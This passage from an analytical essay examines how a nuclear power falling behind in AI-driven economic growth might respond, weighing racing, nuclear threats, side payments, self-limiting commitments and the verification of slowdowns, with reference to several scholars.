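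1 / 9 = 11 per cent

This result depends heavily on what a country would gain by racing alone. If that were worth 9 points instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, each would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman keep the value low because they expect racing to bring a high risk of war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy at home. A government that thought it could manage those risks would place a higher value on racing alone.

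The most relevant part of their paper for a country outgrown by its rival's economy is a brief discussion of slower leads. They doubt that one country could pull away gradually, because its rivals would see the result coming and could intervene, and because the technology would spread. But if the technology spread, the laggard would have much less need to intervene. The dangerous case is one in which the lead grows slowly enough for everyone to see and the technology does not spread.

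### A nuclear threat against peaceful growth

A state that is falling behind might threaten nuclear war if it has few other ways to respond, and Russia is the most likely candidate. Charles Ferguson argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that Russia lags badly in everything from semiconductors to AI models, and that Putin's war in Ukraine may leave it with natural resources, nuclear weapons and "virtually nothing else". But Russia's economy is already so much smaller than America's that being outgrown further might not change its position much. China has more to lose than Russia and better ways to respond.

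A nuclear threat to stop a rival's growth would be hard to believe, because carrying it out would mean committing national suicide to avoid becoming relatively poorer, when no one had attacked. The state making the threat would also need to specify what its rival must stop doing. This would be difficult because growth comes from millions of decisions by companies and households, and no level of output marks the point at which a rival becomes too rich.

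Nuclear powers have considered using force against rising rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the United States was much stronger than its rival and had a definite target, yet it let the rival build the bomb. A state that threatened war because a rival was outgrowing it would have neither advantage.

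A narrower demand could work better. By the earlier arithmetic for nuclear crises, a leader that valued its growth at 20 and put the harm of nuclear war at 100 would accept up to a 17 per cent risk of war rather than stop growing. If the laggard asked only for an end to a chip embargo that the leader valued at 2, the leader should give way once the risk passed 2 per cent. Mueller makes the related point that people take nuclear threats seriously even when they doubt them, because the possible loss is so great. A laggard might therefore get some chips or a seat in negotiations, but not an end to its rival's growth.

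### What the leader could offer

A fast-growing leader could easily afford to make its rival richer. Suppose the leader's output doubles from 100 to 200 in a year, while the laggard's grows from 57 to about 59. Giving the laggard 5 per cent of the leader's increase would raise the laggard's income by almost 9 per cent, more than twice what its own growth had added. But its income would still fall from 57 per cent of the leader's to about 33. To keep the laggard at 57 per cent, the leader would have to hand over about 35 per cent of the increase. A deal is therefore much more likely if the laggard's government wants higher living standards than if it wants to remain the leader's equal.

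The laggard would also have to trust the leader to keep paying after it had become far stronger. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't solve this problem by limiting their own future power, as states sometimes do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. A leader in AI could limit itself by placing part of its computing capacity in the laggard's territory, where it would be hard to take back. That would help the laggard keep up, so the leader would have to value peace more than a growing lead.

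Copeland thinks stronger states sometimes make this choice. He interprets American trade with China from 1985 to 2010 partly as a way to gain Chinese cooperation, even though it helped China catch up. Mueller suggests joint AI development, or even leaving American AI infrastructure vulnerable to attack as a guarantee of good behaviour. He admits the second would be difficult because the infrastructure is large and mostly privately owned. He also warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals judge a state more by its actions than its promises. A leader that waited until its economy had taken off to start reassuring its rivals would probably be too late.

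Slowing down would give both sides more time. In Powell's model, the rising state can still end up just as strong, as long as power shifts less in each round of bargaining. The main difficulty is checking that the leader has slowed down. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify a ban on building superintelligence because building it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Charles Ferguson considers reliable verification nearly impossible, since developers can hide or falsify software and training data. Katzke and Futerman accept that controls on AI in general are unlikely to work, because civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. An agreement to limit AI-driven growth would face the same problem across the whole economy.

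Even without a deal, a nuclear power might accept being outgrown because war is the more obvious danger. A leader can easily imagine losing the capital in an afternoon, while the harm from a rival's growth is uncertain and mostly in the future. Mueller notes that states rarely go to war with each other even though hostility between them is common, and he expects wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter.

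Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 although many of them thought they would probably lose. Fordham points out that assassinations and other pressures had helped produce leaders who would not compromise on Japan's rank as a great power. Different leaders might have chosen differently, as Grishin might have if he had led the Soviet Union instead of Gorbachev. Growth rates alone are therefore not enough to predict whether a state that is falling behind will fight.
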